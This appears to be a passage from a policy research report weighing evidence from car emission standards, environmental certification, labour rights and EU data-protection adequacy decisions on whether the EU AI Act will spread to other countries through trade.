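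The best evidence on this step comes from a Japanese subsidy. From 2009, Japan paid buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 for a new car that beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) compares models that Japanese firms sold in both Japan and the United States with models they sold in the United States but not in Japan. The two groups had followed similar trends before the subsidy. Afterwards, the fuel economy of the first group rose by 8.65 percent in the United States relative to the second. That was about a third of the 25.2 percent rise in Japan, although American buyers received no subsidy.

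American carmakers, who sell very little in Japan, showed no such effect. The effect was larger for models built mainly in one place, and for models whose Japanese and American versions had been similar before the subsidy. This fits the cost argument well. It also means that firms only partly apply a foreign requirement at home, and hardly apply it at all to some products. Ito and colleagues found similar results in Germany and India.

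*EU effect* (2016), a study listed by the European Commission's research centre, used emissions data and concluded that cars built to Euro standards spread through exports to countries that didn't require them. If so, a country can get cleaner cars without changing its law. This de facto effect weakens the case for a law as much as it strengthens it, because the government already has some of the benefits the law would bring.

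### What carmakers asked their governments for

Trading up also requires exporters to want the strict rule at home, and the European record on this is mixed. Saikawa describes an early dispute that fits the theory quite well. Germany and Britain proposed the American limits in the United Nations body that set Europe's car standards at the time, but France vetoed them, and Europe adopted weaker limits of its own.

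*The power and limits of expertise* (Näsman and Pitteloud, 2022), which draws on Swedish and Swiss archives, finds that by the late 1970s British representatives had joined those who were cautious about or hostile to tighter limits. *Liberal Environmentalism* (Ballor, 2023) explains that British firms had invested in "lean-burn" engines, which used less fuel and cost less than a catalytic converter but met only the lowest standards. The European branches of American carmakers sided with Britain, although they could already meet the American limits, because they built and sold their European cars in Europe and benefited from cheaper rules there.

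In 1983 the German government announced that it would require American-level limits from 1986. Ballor writes that it wanted to align its rules with those of Germany's largest overseas export market. BMW and Daimler-Benz welcomed the plan, and Volkswagen had begun to fit catalytic converters, but the German carmakers' association rejected it at once, citing the cost for small cars. The government also faced strong public pressure, as Green parties were rising and scientists had linked acid rain, to which car exhaust contributes, to the death of German forests.

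A European compromise in 1985 set limits by engine size, with the longest delays for the small cars that French and Italian firms made. Denmark blocked it for two years because it considered the limits too weak. In 1989 the member states agreed on American-level limits for all cars, which led to Euro 1. By then most large carmakers were willing to accept stricter limits in return for a single rule across Europe. Peugeot, which had invested in lean-burn engines, was the main exception.

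Sweden is the hardest case for the theory because its carmakers had good reason to support American rules at home, yet Näsman and Pitteloud show that they fought them. Volvo developed the first modern catalytic converter system for the American market, and both Volvo and Saab already built cars to American rules. The Swedish government adopted American limits in 1972 against their opposition, relying on its own testing laboratory for technical advice. Between 1979 and 1983 the industry campaigned publicly against unleaded petrol and stricter limits. Its resistance faded only when West Germany, a far larger market for Swedish cars, announced its plan.

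Sweden accounted for about 2 percent of the European car market, so a strict Swedish rule would have saved Volvo and Saab very little and added one more set of tests. The companies wanted the rule that applied to most of their European customers. An exporter that can meet a strict foreign standard therefore won't necessarily ask for one at home. It may prefer to wait until a big neighbouring market adopts one.

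Some countries without a car industry to protect also favored strict limits. Denmark and the Netherlands generally supported strict European limits, and Switzerland planned American-level limits for 1986 under pressure from environmental groups. Car dealers and oil importers led the opposition to a stricter Swiss proposal, which voters rejected in 1977 after the government had promised its own plan. Swiss and Swedish officials then worked together on common rules, partly because neither country wanted to act alone.

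China's adoption of the European limits in 2000 is the main case from outside the rich countries. Saikawa's evidence of lobbying there comes from interviews with eighteen car industry managers, ten researchers, eight local officials and five professors. The interviews took place in 2008 and 2009, at least eight years after the decision, and people may have remembered it as simpler than it was. China had few car exports to strict markets when it adopted the limits. Much of its car technology came through joint ventures, in which foreign companies could own no more than half and at least 40 percent of the parts had to be local. The government waited until it was confident that the limits wouldn't harm the industry. Industrial policy and foreign investors explain the adoption at least as well as exports do.

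Carmakers in Vietnam seem to have waited for the government to require cleaner cars. Saikawa cites a 2007 newspaper report that carmakers there, especially those with foreign owners, could meet stricter limits but "won't exert themselves unless the government forces them to".

### Whether exports were the cause

The statistics don't establish how much of the link between exports and strict rules is caused by exports, but the cases help answer this.

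A country whose factories learn to build modern engines will sell more to strict markets and will also find strict rules cheaper to adopt. Fixed effects account for this only if the difference between countries is permanent. If an industry modernises over ten years, its exports can grow while its country's rules tighten, without either causing the other. Using the previous year's exports, as both studies do, only partly solves this problem, because carmakers plan models several years ahead and governments often announce rules long before they apply.

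Air-quality politics is the second problem, because neither study measures smog or the strength of environmental campaigns. Saikawa had no data back to 1980 on the pollutants that the limits cover, so she used carbon dioxide from transport. That tracks the number of cars fairly well, but public anger about cars doesn't always rise with their number, so its lack of effect in her model is weak evidence that pollution didn't matter. Perkins and Neumayer control for income, city populations and the number of cars, which are only slightly better substitutes. If countries that trade with Europe also absorb European ideas about clean air, both studies overstate the effect of exports.

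Exports could lead countries to tighten emission rules without any lobbying. Perkins and Neumayer point out that governments may follow the example of their main customers, or tighten rules to make their carmakers more competitive. Campaigners can also argue that local factories already build cleaner cars for export. Neither data set records who asked for the law. Some countries have also adopted limits as a group. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition reports that the East African countries agreed on a common minimum of Euro 4 in 2022.

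Still, both studies find that countries selling to strict markets tend to have stricter rules, even though the studies differ in their measures, periods and questions. The link holds when countries are compared only with themselves. Exports seem likely to have pushed some governments towards stricter limits, probably by less than the headline estimates and mostly where governments had other reasons to act.

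### How much depends on cars

Cars made this easier partly because their exhaust is easy to test before a model goes on sale, though enforcement varies. AQMx, a source of guidance on air quality, reports that many low- and middle-income countries remain at Euro 2 or 3 or have no effective standards, and that weak import controls often let in old, high-emitting used cars.

The numbered Euro emission standards also gave legislators something short to copy, and carmakers could buy parts that met them. A government that copied the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems today, before the technical standards are finished, would have no single number to test against. Its exporters couldn't yet be sure that a product approved at home would pass in Europe.

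The need for unleaded petrol gave carmakers another reason to involve the state. They couldn't sell catalyst cars at home until filling stations stocked it, and refiners mostly improved fuel only when governments made them. A firm that sells recruitment software can sell its European version at home without waiting for a similar change, so it has one less reason to ask for a law.

This evidence applies most closely to AI inside cars, such as driver assistance. The EU will regulate those systems mainly through vehicle approval, so a country that follows the EU in order to export cars would probably change its vehicle regulations, and anyone who looked only at its AI law would miss the change.

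## What voluntary standards, labour rights and pollution show

Much AI regulation concerns how a company develops a system, and that process is harder to inspect than a car's exhaust. Political scientists have studied whether trade spreads rules about conduct on environmental management, workers' rights and industrial pollution.

### Certificates for how a company is run

The closest parallel to AI rules is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. A factory earns the certificate by setting up a system for managing its effects on the environment, but it does not have to pollute less. *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2004) explains that the factory only commits to improving, and ISO accepts the management system as evidence of that commitment. ISO has since published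 a similar standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO 14001 is voluntary, so firms adopt it largely because their customers and other outsiders value it. Ford and General Motors, for instance, announced that their direct suppliers would need it by 2003 or 2004. Adoption varied widely between countries. In December 2001 Japan had 5,556 certified facilities, while the United States, with a much larger economy, had 1,042. By the end of 2009 the world total had passed 220,000, according to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*.

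Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged certification only where a country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. Their earlier study of 59 countries also found more certificates in countries whose trading partners had them. Firms certified more often where governments set strict environmental rules but enforced them flexibly and seldom ended up in court. Potoski and Prakash reason that a firm under strict rules already has much of the required system in place, so the certificate costs it less.

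Foreign investment seems to work in a similar way. In *Investing Up*, Prakash and Potoski (2007) used data from 1996 to 2002 to examine when multinational companies carry environmental practices from their home countries to their foreign operations. They found that foreign investment was associated with more certification only when it came from countries where certification was already common. Perkins and Neumayer had no such data on carmakers' investors, which may be one reason they found little evidence of investing up.

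These are associations between countries, and some may have a simpler cause. A multinational that certifies all its plants under one company policy would raise certification figures in several trading partners at once, even if no customer had asked for certification.

The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Delmas and Montiel (2008) studied only the chemical industry, in 113 countries from 2000 to 2003, and found no significant effect of trade on ISO 14001 adoption. Chemical firms adopted the standard more where they had experience with other voluntary standards, where the government was committed to such systems and where international campaign groups were active.

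Trade did matter for one of those other standards, Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the Canadian chemical industry started in 1985, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* (Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash, 2019) examined when national chemical associations joined, using data on 195 countries from 1985 to 2017. Associations in developing countries were more likely to join if their members exported chemicals to countries that already belonged, but the total volume of chemical trade made no difference. The estimated increase in the likelihood of joining was 566 percent, but only 17 lower- and middle-income countries had joined, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

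All this work measures what firms and their associations do voluntarily, which is its main weakness as evidence about AI laws. A parts maker in Thailand can satisfy a German customer with a certificate without any change in Thai law. The certificate may even remove a reason to lobby for a law, since the exporter already has the proof its customer wants.

### Whether certified firms pollute less

The certificate would do little for the public if it changed only paperwork. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, compared certification with pollution in up to 138 countries between 1991 and 2005. A 1 percent increase in certification was associated with about 0.064 percent less sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal and oil. At that rate, a country that doubled its certificates would emit about 4 percent less. They found no significant link with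 water pollution, which they measured in 72 countries.

They had expected this difference because firms, regulators and campaigners pay more attention to pollution that people notice, and dirty air is easier to notice than dirty water. But the data describe whole countries, so they can't show whether the certified factories were the ones that became cleaner. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), Potoski and Prakash add that the certificate's effect depends on how strict a country's own environmental regulation is, which helps explain why researchers have found it effective in some places and useless in others.

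If the same holds for AI, companies with a certified management system will probably do most about failures that users can see, such as a chatbot that insults them. They will probably do less about failures that, like water pollution, are harder to see, such as a recruitment program that ranks some groups lower.

### Labour laws and labour practices

Research on labour rights is more relevant to what governments do, because the data cover laws as well as conduct. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) covers 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. World trade rules let an importing country refuse goods made by prisoners, but generally not goods from a factory that bans unions. Most of the pressure comes from companies that fear campaigns and boycotts at home. Nike began auditing its suppliers after reports of abuse at their factories in the 1990s.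 It was buying from more than 700 factories in 47 countries, which employed about 700,000 workers, while Nike itself employed fewer than 25,000 people.

The data cover workers' collective rights to form unions, bargain with employers and strike. Researchers had used reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and an international union federation to record which of 37 kinds of violation occurred in each country each year. These included defects in the law, such as a general ban on unions, and abuses in practice, such as dismissing union members. Greenhill and colleagues turned these records into one score for laws (0 to 28.5) and one for practices (0 to 27.5), with higher scores meaning better protection. The two scores are only weakly correlated (0.27) because many governments break or ignore their own labour laws.

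For each exporting country they then averaged its customers' scores, weighting each customer by its share of the country's exports. A country that sends half its exports to a market scoring 28 and half to a market scoring 20 gets 24, whether it exports a little or a lot. They tested the total volume of trade separately. These are some of their figures for 2002:

| Country | Its own score for laws | Average score of its customers | Largest customer |
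|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 10.25 | 27.40 | Belgium, 68% |
| Turkey | 12.75 | 24.20 | Germany, 18% |
| Thailand | 21.00 | 22.00 | United States, 20% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 22.50 | 24.00 | United States, 50% |

Across all 90 countries, when a country's customers scored one point higher on their laws, its own laws scored 0.2 points higher a year later and about 0.3 points higher after three years, other things equal. Neither the volume of trade nor new foreign investment had a significant effect. Strict customers don't guarantee strict rules, however, since Congo had the worst laws even though its customers had the best.

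In the table, Congo's customers scored 5.4 points above Thailand's. The estimates imply that this difference alone would put Congo's laws about 1.6 points ahead of Thailand's after three years. The lead would eventually grow to about 4 points, because the model carries part of each year's score into the next. Congo's laws actually scored almost 11 points below Thailand's, so conditions inside each country must matter a good deal more than its customers do.

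The link was much weaker for practices than for laws. It was statistically significant only after three years, and it disappeared when Greenhill and colleagues controlled for worldwide changes from year to year, or for colonial and other cultural ties. The link for laws remained after both adjustments.

They attribute the difference to the fact that passing a law is cheap and easy for outsiders to see, while enforcing it is expensive and often unpopular with employers. A campaigner in London can read a foreign labour code without visiting a factory, so they argue that the text of a law is more like a product standard than a process standard. The same is true of an AI law, which foreign officials and customers can easily read.

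Conditions in trade agreements showed a similar split. Countries in agreements with enforceable human rights clauses had law scores almost a point higher, but their practices were no better. Countries in agreements with unenforceable clauses had worse practices a year later. Greenhill and colleagues suggest that abusive governments may prefer to sign such agreements.

Cambodia did change its practices under an unusual arrangement with the United States. From 1999 to 2004 the United States let it export more clothing and textiles in return for enforcing its labour laws, and ILO monitors inspected the factories. Textiles and clothing brought in 80 percent of Cambodia's export earnings, so the offer was valuable. Studies that Greenhill and colleagues cite found that employers respected union rights widely, though not completely. The monitoring probably mattered as much as the promise of trade,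 because firms knew that outsiders would inspect them.

One objection to the statistical result is that importers may choose suppliers from countries with good labour laws. Greenhill and colleagues tested this by replacing actual exports with exports predicted from distance, size and shared language, none of which depends on labour rights. The results hardly changed. A stronger objection is that they mostly compared countries with one another. When they compared each country only with itself over time, as Perkins and Neumayer did in their car study, the link was significant only after they left out income and population, so lasting differences between countries may explain part of the link.

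The link also does not show that standards rose. Some countries sold mainly to markets with weaker protection than their own, and the estimate would look the same if trade with those markets had lowered their standards. Greenhill and colleagues think this unlikely for laws, which governments seldom weaken. But average scores for both laws and practices fell slightly over the period, so at best trade slowed the decline.

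### Competition for foreign investment

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, used the same scores to study the influence of countries that compete with each other, instead of countries that buy their exports. In 135 countries over 17 years, labour standards in one country tended to fall when standards elsewhere fell. They attribute this to governments competing for foreign investment.

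Their working paper, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), gives a fuller account, covering 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. For each country they averaged the labour rights scores of all the others, giving larger economies more weight. If every other country's score fell by one point, the country's own score fell by about 0.4. The effect was clear for practices, but for laws it was significant only under some alternative weightings. Countries that already had weak protection responded most strongly, and mainly to one another.

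Together, the two labour studies suggest that governments improve their labour laws when the countries they export to have good ones, and relax enforcement when their rivals do. The working paper also found that countries that had ratified the ILO's conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices, which fits this reading.

However, the evidence for a race to the bottom is fairly thin. Davies and Vadlamannati had no measure of which countries were competing for the same investment, and they infer the motive from falling scores. Their method allows for a steady worldwide trend but not for separate shocks in each year. When they did allow for those, the result reversed, and countries appeared to move strongly in opposite directions. They argue that this test is flawed because it compares each country with the average of the others, so within any year a country with good protection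 is automatically compared with a lower average than one with poor protection. They have a point, but the result deserves less confidence because it depends on this choice.

The pattern also varied by region. It appeared in Latin America and, for practices, in the Middle East and North Africa, but not in Europe or sub-Saharan Africa. Asian countries seemed to move in opposite directions, but this effect disappeared when Davies and Vadlamannati excluded China and India. These results give little basis for predicting what South Korea or Vietnam will do.

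Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, later studied competition for export sales in most of the world's countries over almost three decades and found no sign that it had lowered labour standards. They criticised earlier researchers for treating improvements and declines in rivals' standards alike, although a race to the bottom should make governments react only to declines. They also defined rivals more carefully, by how similar two countries' exports were and how much each sold. Earlier categories were so broad that a country selling cork could count as a close competitor of one selling steel. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi didn't test competition for investment, so their findings don't settle Davies and Vadlamannati's claim.

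All of these studies rely on measures of collective rights, which Janz and Messerschmidt caution against using as a proxy for working conditions in general. A country can protect unions well and still have dangerous factories.

### Pollution among rivals and neighbours

Researchers can avoid the problem of unenforced laws by measuring pollution itself. Cao and Prakash (2010), in *Trade Competition and Domestic Pollution*, did so for 140 countries from 1980 to 2003. They treated two countries as competitors if their firms sold the same products to the same places, such as steel to Japan. They asked whether a country's pollution intensity (pollution relative to economic output) followed that of its competitors.

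Countries' water pollution rose and fell with that of their competitors. For sulphur dioxide, countries responded only when competitors became dirtier. Konisky and Woods found the same one-sided, race-to-the-bottom pattern in American states' enforcement of pollution law.

Cao and Prakash interpret these movements as changes in regulation, but pollution can change for other reasons. If world demand shifts from steel to electronics, competing steel exporters may all become cleaner without any government acting. The water result still shows that rivals may raise each other's standards as well as lower them, as Saikawa argued for car exporters. It isn't obvious why air pollution should behave differently.

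The study closest to Vogel's original example is *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002). It used figures for 1977 to 1994 to test whether other states also followed California in their general spending on pollution control. Fredriksson and Millimet modelled yardstick competition, in which voters judge their own government by comparing it with others. California had a minor influence at best, and even its immediate neighbours didn't seem to follow it.

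Spending on pollution control is an imperfect measure of how strict a state's rules are, because it partly reflects which industries the state has. The result doesn't contradict the history of car emission standards, because those standards set limits on a product. It shows that states that follow a large market's rules for a product don't automatically follow its rules for how factories operate, even within the same country.

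### From factories to AI laws

The share of a middle power's AI products that goes to the EU is therefore likely to be a better guide to European influence than its total exports. The EU AI Act should have more influence than foreign labour laws, because companies must meet its requirements to sell in the EU. But European authorities will rely largely on documents to judge how a company built a system, so the Act's risk management duties are easier to satisfy on paper than a limit on carbon monoxide.

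Competition for investment could matter most after a law has passed. A government that wants both European customers and foreign data centres can adopt strict wording and then appoint few inspectors, delay fines or never impose them. Comparing only the texts of AI laws would make such a country appear to follow the EU, so its enforcement record has to count as evidence too.

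## What the spread of data protection law shows

In data protection, the EU openly states what a government gains by matching its rules, whereas researchers who studied cars, pollution and labour rights had to infer the gain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts sending personal data to other countries. If the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough, companies can send data there as freely as from Germany to France. This finding, called an adequacy decision, depends on a country's laws and how it enforces them, so only a government can obtain one, even though companies can comply with the GDPR on their own.

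### What an adequacy decision is worth

Suppose a Korean manufacturer has a sales office in Frankfurt and stores its customer records in Seoul. The GDPR treats this as a transfer abroad, for which *Global norms and regional innovation* (Le, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) describes three legal routes. If Korea has an adequacy decision, the company needs no further safeguard. Otherwise it usually signs standard contract terms that the Commission has approved, or asks a European regulator to approve binding rules for its whole corporate group. A few exceptions, such as a customer's explicit consent, cover only occasional transfers.

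In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States because American surveillance law gave the authorities too much access. It also made the contract route harder by requiring companies to check whether the other country's law undermines their contracts. An adequacy decision spares every firm in a country that work, including small firms that can't afford specialist lawyers. But it saves costs rather than opening a closed market, and Korean firms that sell to people in Europe still have to obey the GDPR.

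A country doesn't have to copy the GDPR to receive an adequacy decision. In its decision on Japan, the European Commission asked whether "the foreign system as a whole delivers the required level of protection", taking into account people's rights and how well regulators enforce them. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page, the Commission makes a proposal, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states must approve the decision before the Commission adopts it.

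The European Commission can also withdraw the reward. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019), which covers Japan, requires a review within two years and then at least every four years. The Commission may suspend, narrow or repeal the decision if Japanese companies ignore the agreed safeguards, or if the authorities break their promises about access to the data. It has been slow to carry out reviews, holding the first review meeting with Japan almost three years after the decision and publishing the results in April 2023.

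*Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* (Duball) reports that the EU's January 2026 adequacy decision for Brazil was part of a wider trade partnership, and counts 16 other adequacy decisions. Kenya may be next. In November 2026, McGrath and Kassait (2026) announced progress towards mutual adequacy between Kenya and the EU in *Joint press statement*, and named digital trade and investment among the gains.

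### What Japan and South Korea changed

The European Commission prioritized talks with Japan and South Korea because it saw them as key trading partners in Asia. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission wanted "regulatory convergence towards the EU standards" as well as easier trade. Both countries reformed their general data law first, then added special rules for data from the EU, and later extended some of those rules to everyone.

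| Step | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Reform of the general law | Enacted September 2015, in force May 2017 | Passed January 2020, in force August 2020 |
| Special rules for data from the EU | June 2018 | Drafted during talks that ended in March 2021 |
| Adequacy decision | January 2019 | December 2021 |
| Extension of some special rules to all data | April 2022 | Through amendments of 2023 and 2025 |
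| First review published | April 2023 | July 2026 |

According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), the Japanese reform that took effect in 2017 created an independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, and gave individuals enforceable rights. Protection was still weaker than in Europe. Japan's list of sensitive data was shorter, people had no right to see or correct data that a company planned to delete within six months, and the conditions for passing data on from Japan to another country were less strict. In June 2018 the regulator closed these gaps with Supplementary Rules, which bind Japanese companies but protect only data from the EU.

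For about three years, therefore, a European had the right to see records that a Japanese company planned to delete within a few weeks, while a Japanese customer of the same company did not. Japan's parliament removed the difference in a 2020 amendment that took effect in 2022. The Commission cites the amendment as evidence that the adequacy decision helped the two systems converge. But the amendment came out of the regulator's three-yearly review of the law, so the decision was probably one influence among several.

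South Korea's most important change was to strengthen its privacy regulator's powers to investigate and punish. The National Assembly did this in January 2020 by amending the country's three main data privacy laws (National Law Review), and the European Commission (2021) called the reform a major step in the adequacy talks. According to Digital Watch's *EU initiates process to adopt data protection adequacy decision for South Korea*, those talks began in January 2017 and the EU was one of the drivers of the reform. The Korean regulator also wrote Supplementary Rules to bridge the remaining differences with EU law (Legal 500, *Successful Conclusion of Adequacy Talks*). These rules clarify when a company may use European data for a new purpose, and require it to notify people whose data it obtained from someone else.

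According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), Korea has since written several of the special rules into its general law, including limits on sending data to further countries, and its regulator will revoke the special versions. The regulator has also fined Google and Meta and investigated DeepSeek and AliExpress. This is better evidence of enforcement than the labour studies found. The Commission nevertheless recommended random checks on whether companies follow the Supplementary Rules, which suggests that it doesn't fully know how well the rules work.

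In 2023 Korea also gave people a right to move their data between companies and protections against automated decisions. It already had its adequacy decision, although the changes may have helped it through the review. Japan kept its status without any dedicated provision on automated decisions, the data protection issue closest to AI. The Commission reasoned that the European company that collected the data would normally make such decisions and would be subject to the GDPR.

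### What the governments said they wanted

Officials on both sides described these arrangements largely in terms of trade. The Commission's report on Korea refers to "privileged market access" and presents free data flows as a complement to the 2011 trade agreement. The European Commission (2026) puts trade between the EU and Korea at more than €150 billion a year. According to eucrim's *Commission Adopted Adequacy Decision for South Korea*, the decision also makes it easier for Korea to exchange data with other countries that accept the EU's assessments, such as Argentina, Israel and Switzerland. In September 2025, Korea recognised the EU's data protection as equivalent to its own.

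These are mostly governments' accounts of deals they had made. They don't show Korean or Japanese exporters lobbying for stricter domestic law, which the theory of trading up predicts. The Supplementary Rules are stronger evidence of a market-access motive, because neither government had any obvious reason, other than the talks with Brussels, to write rules that protected only data from Europe. Their narrow scope also shows that a country can tighten its rules just enough to satisfy a foreign market, much as a firm can make one version of a product for export and another for home.

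The motive for the general reforms is less clear. In *The EU's Digital Footprint*, Zhang (2025) reports that a 1998 Japanese government document treated the EU's data protection directive as a policy target. Officials also referred to European texts while drafting Japan's first private-sector law, which passed in 2003. This was long before the 2019 decision, but the 1995 directive already restricted data transfers to countries without adequate protection. Japan could have had both commercial and intellectual reasons to follow it.

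### Why other countries copied European data law

The separate Brussels effects listed by the legal scholar Greenleaf include the direct reach of EU law, the de jure effect, the de facto effect, and the adoption of EU standards in international agreements or technical standards, which other countries then write into their own laws. He classes the spread of laws resembling the GDPR as de jure and says that Bradford's de facto effect doesn't explain it. On this view, legislatures copied the GDPR without waiting for companies to adopt it worldwide and then lobby for it. The categories describe how a rule spread but not why a legislature wanted it, so they don't show whether a country hoped for an EU adequacy decision or simply needed a good model.

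Graham Greenleaf's surveys counted 120 countries with a national data privacy law in 2017 and 162 in 2023. Most of the countries on the later list had therefore legislated before the GDPR applied, though many could draw on the EU's 1995 directive. Even excluding EU members, countries with such laws far outnumber the 17 adequacy decisions. Some governments may have hoped for a decision they never got, but the prospect of one can't by itself explain why so many legislated.

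Zhang's study compares Japan with Singapore, another rich Asian economy with close ties to the EU. For 28 kinds of provision, such as breach notification and limits on how long companies keep data, it records when each country first adopted a European version.

| Period | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| To the first date (2005 for Japan, 2002 for Singapore) | 3 | 4 |
| To the second date (2016 for Japan, 2013 for Singapore) | 12 | 3 |
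| To 2022 | 2 | 2 |

For Japan, Zhang emphasises socialisation, meaning that officials came to accept European norms through years of contact in international organisations and bilateral talks. For Singapore, Zhang emphasises competition. Hong Kong had passed a privacy law in 1996, and in 2002 a Singaporean advisory committee warned that inadequate protection could put local firms at a disadvantage. The EU was then Singapore's third-largest export market. Singapore responded with a voluntary code and did not pass a binding law until 2012. Most of the European elements Singapore adopted concern how data is handled and transferred across borders.

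The evidence doesn't clearly separate these motives, which Zhang acknowledges are hard to isolate. The study counts negotiations for the EU–Japan trade agreement as evidence of socialisation, although a government negotiating a trade deal plainly has commercial aims. It counts aid, investment, trade restrictions and fines as indicators of an incentive, but not adequacy. The Singaporean committee's warning about European rules also sounds like concern for market access. If so, Singapore had the more openly commercial motive but copied less than Japan, and concentrated on the parts that mattered for business.

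Le and colleagues examined the six largest economies of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines had data protection laws before the GDPR, and these drew mainly on the work of international organisations such as the OECD. Singapore and Malaysia later added elements that resemble the GDPR. Thailand's 2019 law and Indonesia's 2022 law followed the GDPR more directly. Indonesia still requires government agencies to keep data inside the country, which conflicts with the European preference for letting data move across borders.

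Le and colleagues give three reasons why the later laws look more European. Legislators had seen the GDPR in operation, they had no older law to amend, and they wanted easier data flows and market access. Any of these could produce the same text, and the study does not test which of them did. As evidence of a strong motive, Le and colleagues note that the EU accounted for 7.1 percent of Thailand's goods trade in 2023, but goods trade is a poor measure of how many Thai firms handle European data. None of the six countries has an adequacy decision. Corning, whom Zhang cites, studied four of them and concluded that local demand for regulation mattered and that the GDPR served as a template.

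Proximity is a separate explanation. Earlier work that Zhang reviews found that countries near the EU are more likely to adopt its laws, partly because of their neighbourhood agreements with Brussels. Japan, Singapore and the other ASEAN countries are far from the EU, so proximity can't explain the differences between them. Nor can these comparisons measure its influence, which would require comparing near and distant countries with similar trade.

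Trade explains the Supplementary Rules well and probably influenced the Japanese and Korean reforms, but much of the wider spread of data protection law looks like imitation. Unlike Perkins and Neumayer in their work on cars, neither Zhang nor Le and colleagues test their explanations against trade figures.

### What the AI Act offers instead

The AI Act has no equivalent of the adequacy decision, so the Commission can't declare Korea's AI law good enough and let Korean products in on that basis.

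The Act does allow for testing abroad. Under Article 39, conformity assessment bodies in another country may do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. With such an agreement, a Korean laboratory could certify a Korean diagnostic device containing AI for sale in Europe, and the manufacturer wouldn't have to hire a European body. Under the Act's recitals, the Commission should pursue these mutual recognition agreements, but the EU doesn't appear to have concluded one for AI as of early December 2026.

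Le and colleagues describe agreements that let foreign laboratories test products against EU rules as an incentive parallel to adequacy, but the incentive is much weaker. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, the maker assesses its own system, so a foreign laboratory would not help it. These agreements also depend more on competent laboratories than on similar laws. Under the EU's agreement with Japan, for instance, Japanese bodies can test certain electrical goods against European rules, whatever Japan requires at home.

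A matching law may not be enough to secure market access. Switzerland had aligned its medical device rules with a new EU regulation, but in 2021 the EU would not update the two sides' mutual recognition agreement while wider talks on EU-Swiss relations were stalled. Swiss manufacturers lost their easier access to the EU market and had to appoint representatives there, like other foreign firms.

Almada expects the AI Act to spread less than the GDPR because it faces stiffer competition from other models and because some governments may choose local solutions. The lack of a reward for copying the Act is another reason to expect this. A government that wants to help its AI exporters can train assessors, support laboratories and publish guidance on the European rules without passing a strict domestic law. Trading up or imitation could still lead it to copy the Act.

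The EU also has less influence after a country has copied the Act. Korea revised its Supplementary Rules in close consultation with the Commission, and it could lose its adequacy status if its data protection weakened. The Commission does not review foreign AI laws in this way. A government could adopt the high-risk duties and later reduce the fines or postpone the duties without affecting its exporters' access to the European market.

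## Whether companies apply European AI rules outside Europe

Trading up depends on exporters also selling their strict version at home. Carmakers did this slowly and only in part, even though building a separate version of a car is expensive. A second version of a computer program may cost almost nothing. If so, companies can obey the AI Act in Europe without changing what they do elsewhere, and exporters gain little from a matching law at home.

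### What researchers forecast in 2022

Two forecasts appeared while EU legislators were still negotiating the Act. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect mainly at large American technology companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk. Engler's Brookings article, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, was more cautious and made a separate prediction for each kind of system.

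Engler expected EU rules to have the strongest effect abroad on AI inside products that already need approval, such as medical devices, robotic arms and vehicles. Factories make these in long runs, and a separate run for Europe would raise the price. Once foreign manufacturers had adapted, they would want their own countries' laws to stay close to the EU's. But Engler doubted that the EU would write the detailed rules alone, because the European standards bodies work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments have influence there.

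For AI that helps make decisions about people, Engler thought the outcome would depend on whether the system belonged to an international platform. LinkedIn's recommendations of job candidates draw on a worldwide network of users, so the company can't easily separate out a European model. A developer that builds CV-screening models for individual clients already makes different ones for different jobs and languages, and Engler expected it to extend only some of the duties to clients outside Europe. Automatic logs cost little once the code exists, but human oversight and careful data cleaning cost money for every model.

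He thought most websites would tell all their visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because varying a line of text by country isn't worth the effort. Phone apps, which companies often already tailor to each country, might show the notice only in Europe.

| Kind of system | Engler's forecast | When the European duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Companies comply worldwide, and others help write the standards | August 2028 |
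| Hiring and similar AI on international platforms | Companies comply largely worldwide | December 2027 |
| The same AI built for one client or country | Companies comply mostly in Europe only | December 2027 |
| Chatbot notices on websites | Companies comply worldwide | August 2026 |
| Chatbot notices in phone apps | Some companies comply in Europe only | August 2026 |

Only the chatbot forecasts concern duties that already apply. The law has also changed since Engler wrote, and two of his examples, vehicles and robotic arms, now fall mainly under sector-specific law. Medical devices are therefore the best remaining test of his argument about production runs.

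### Whether only the paperwork differs

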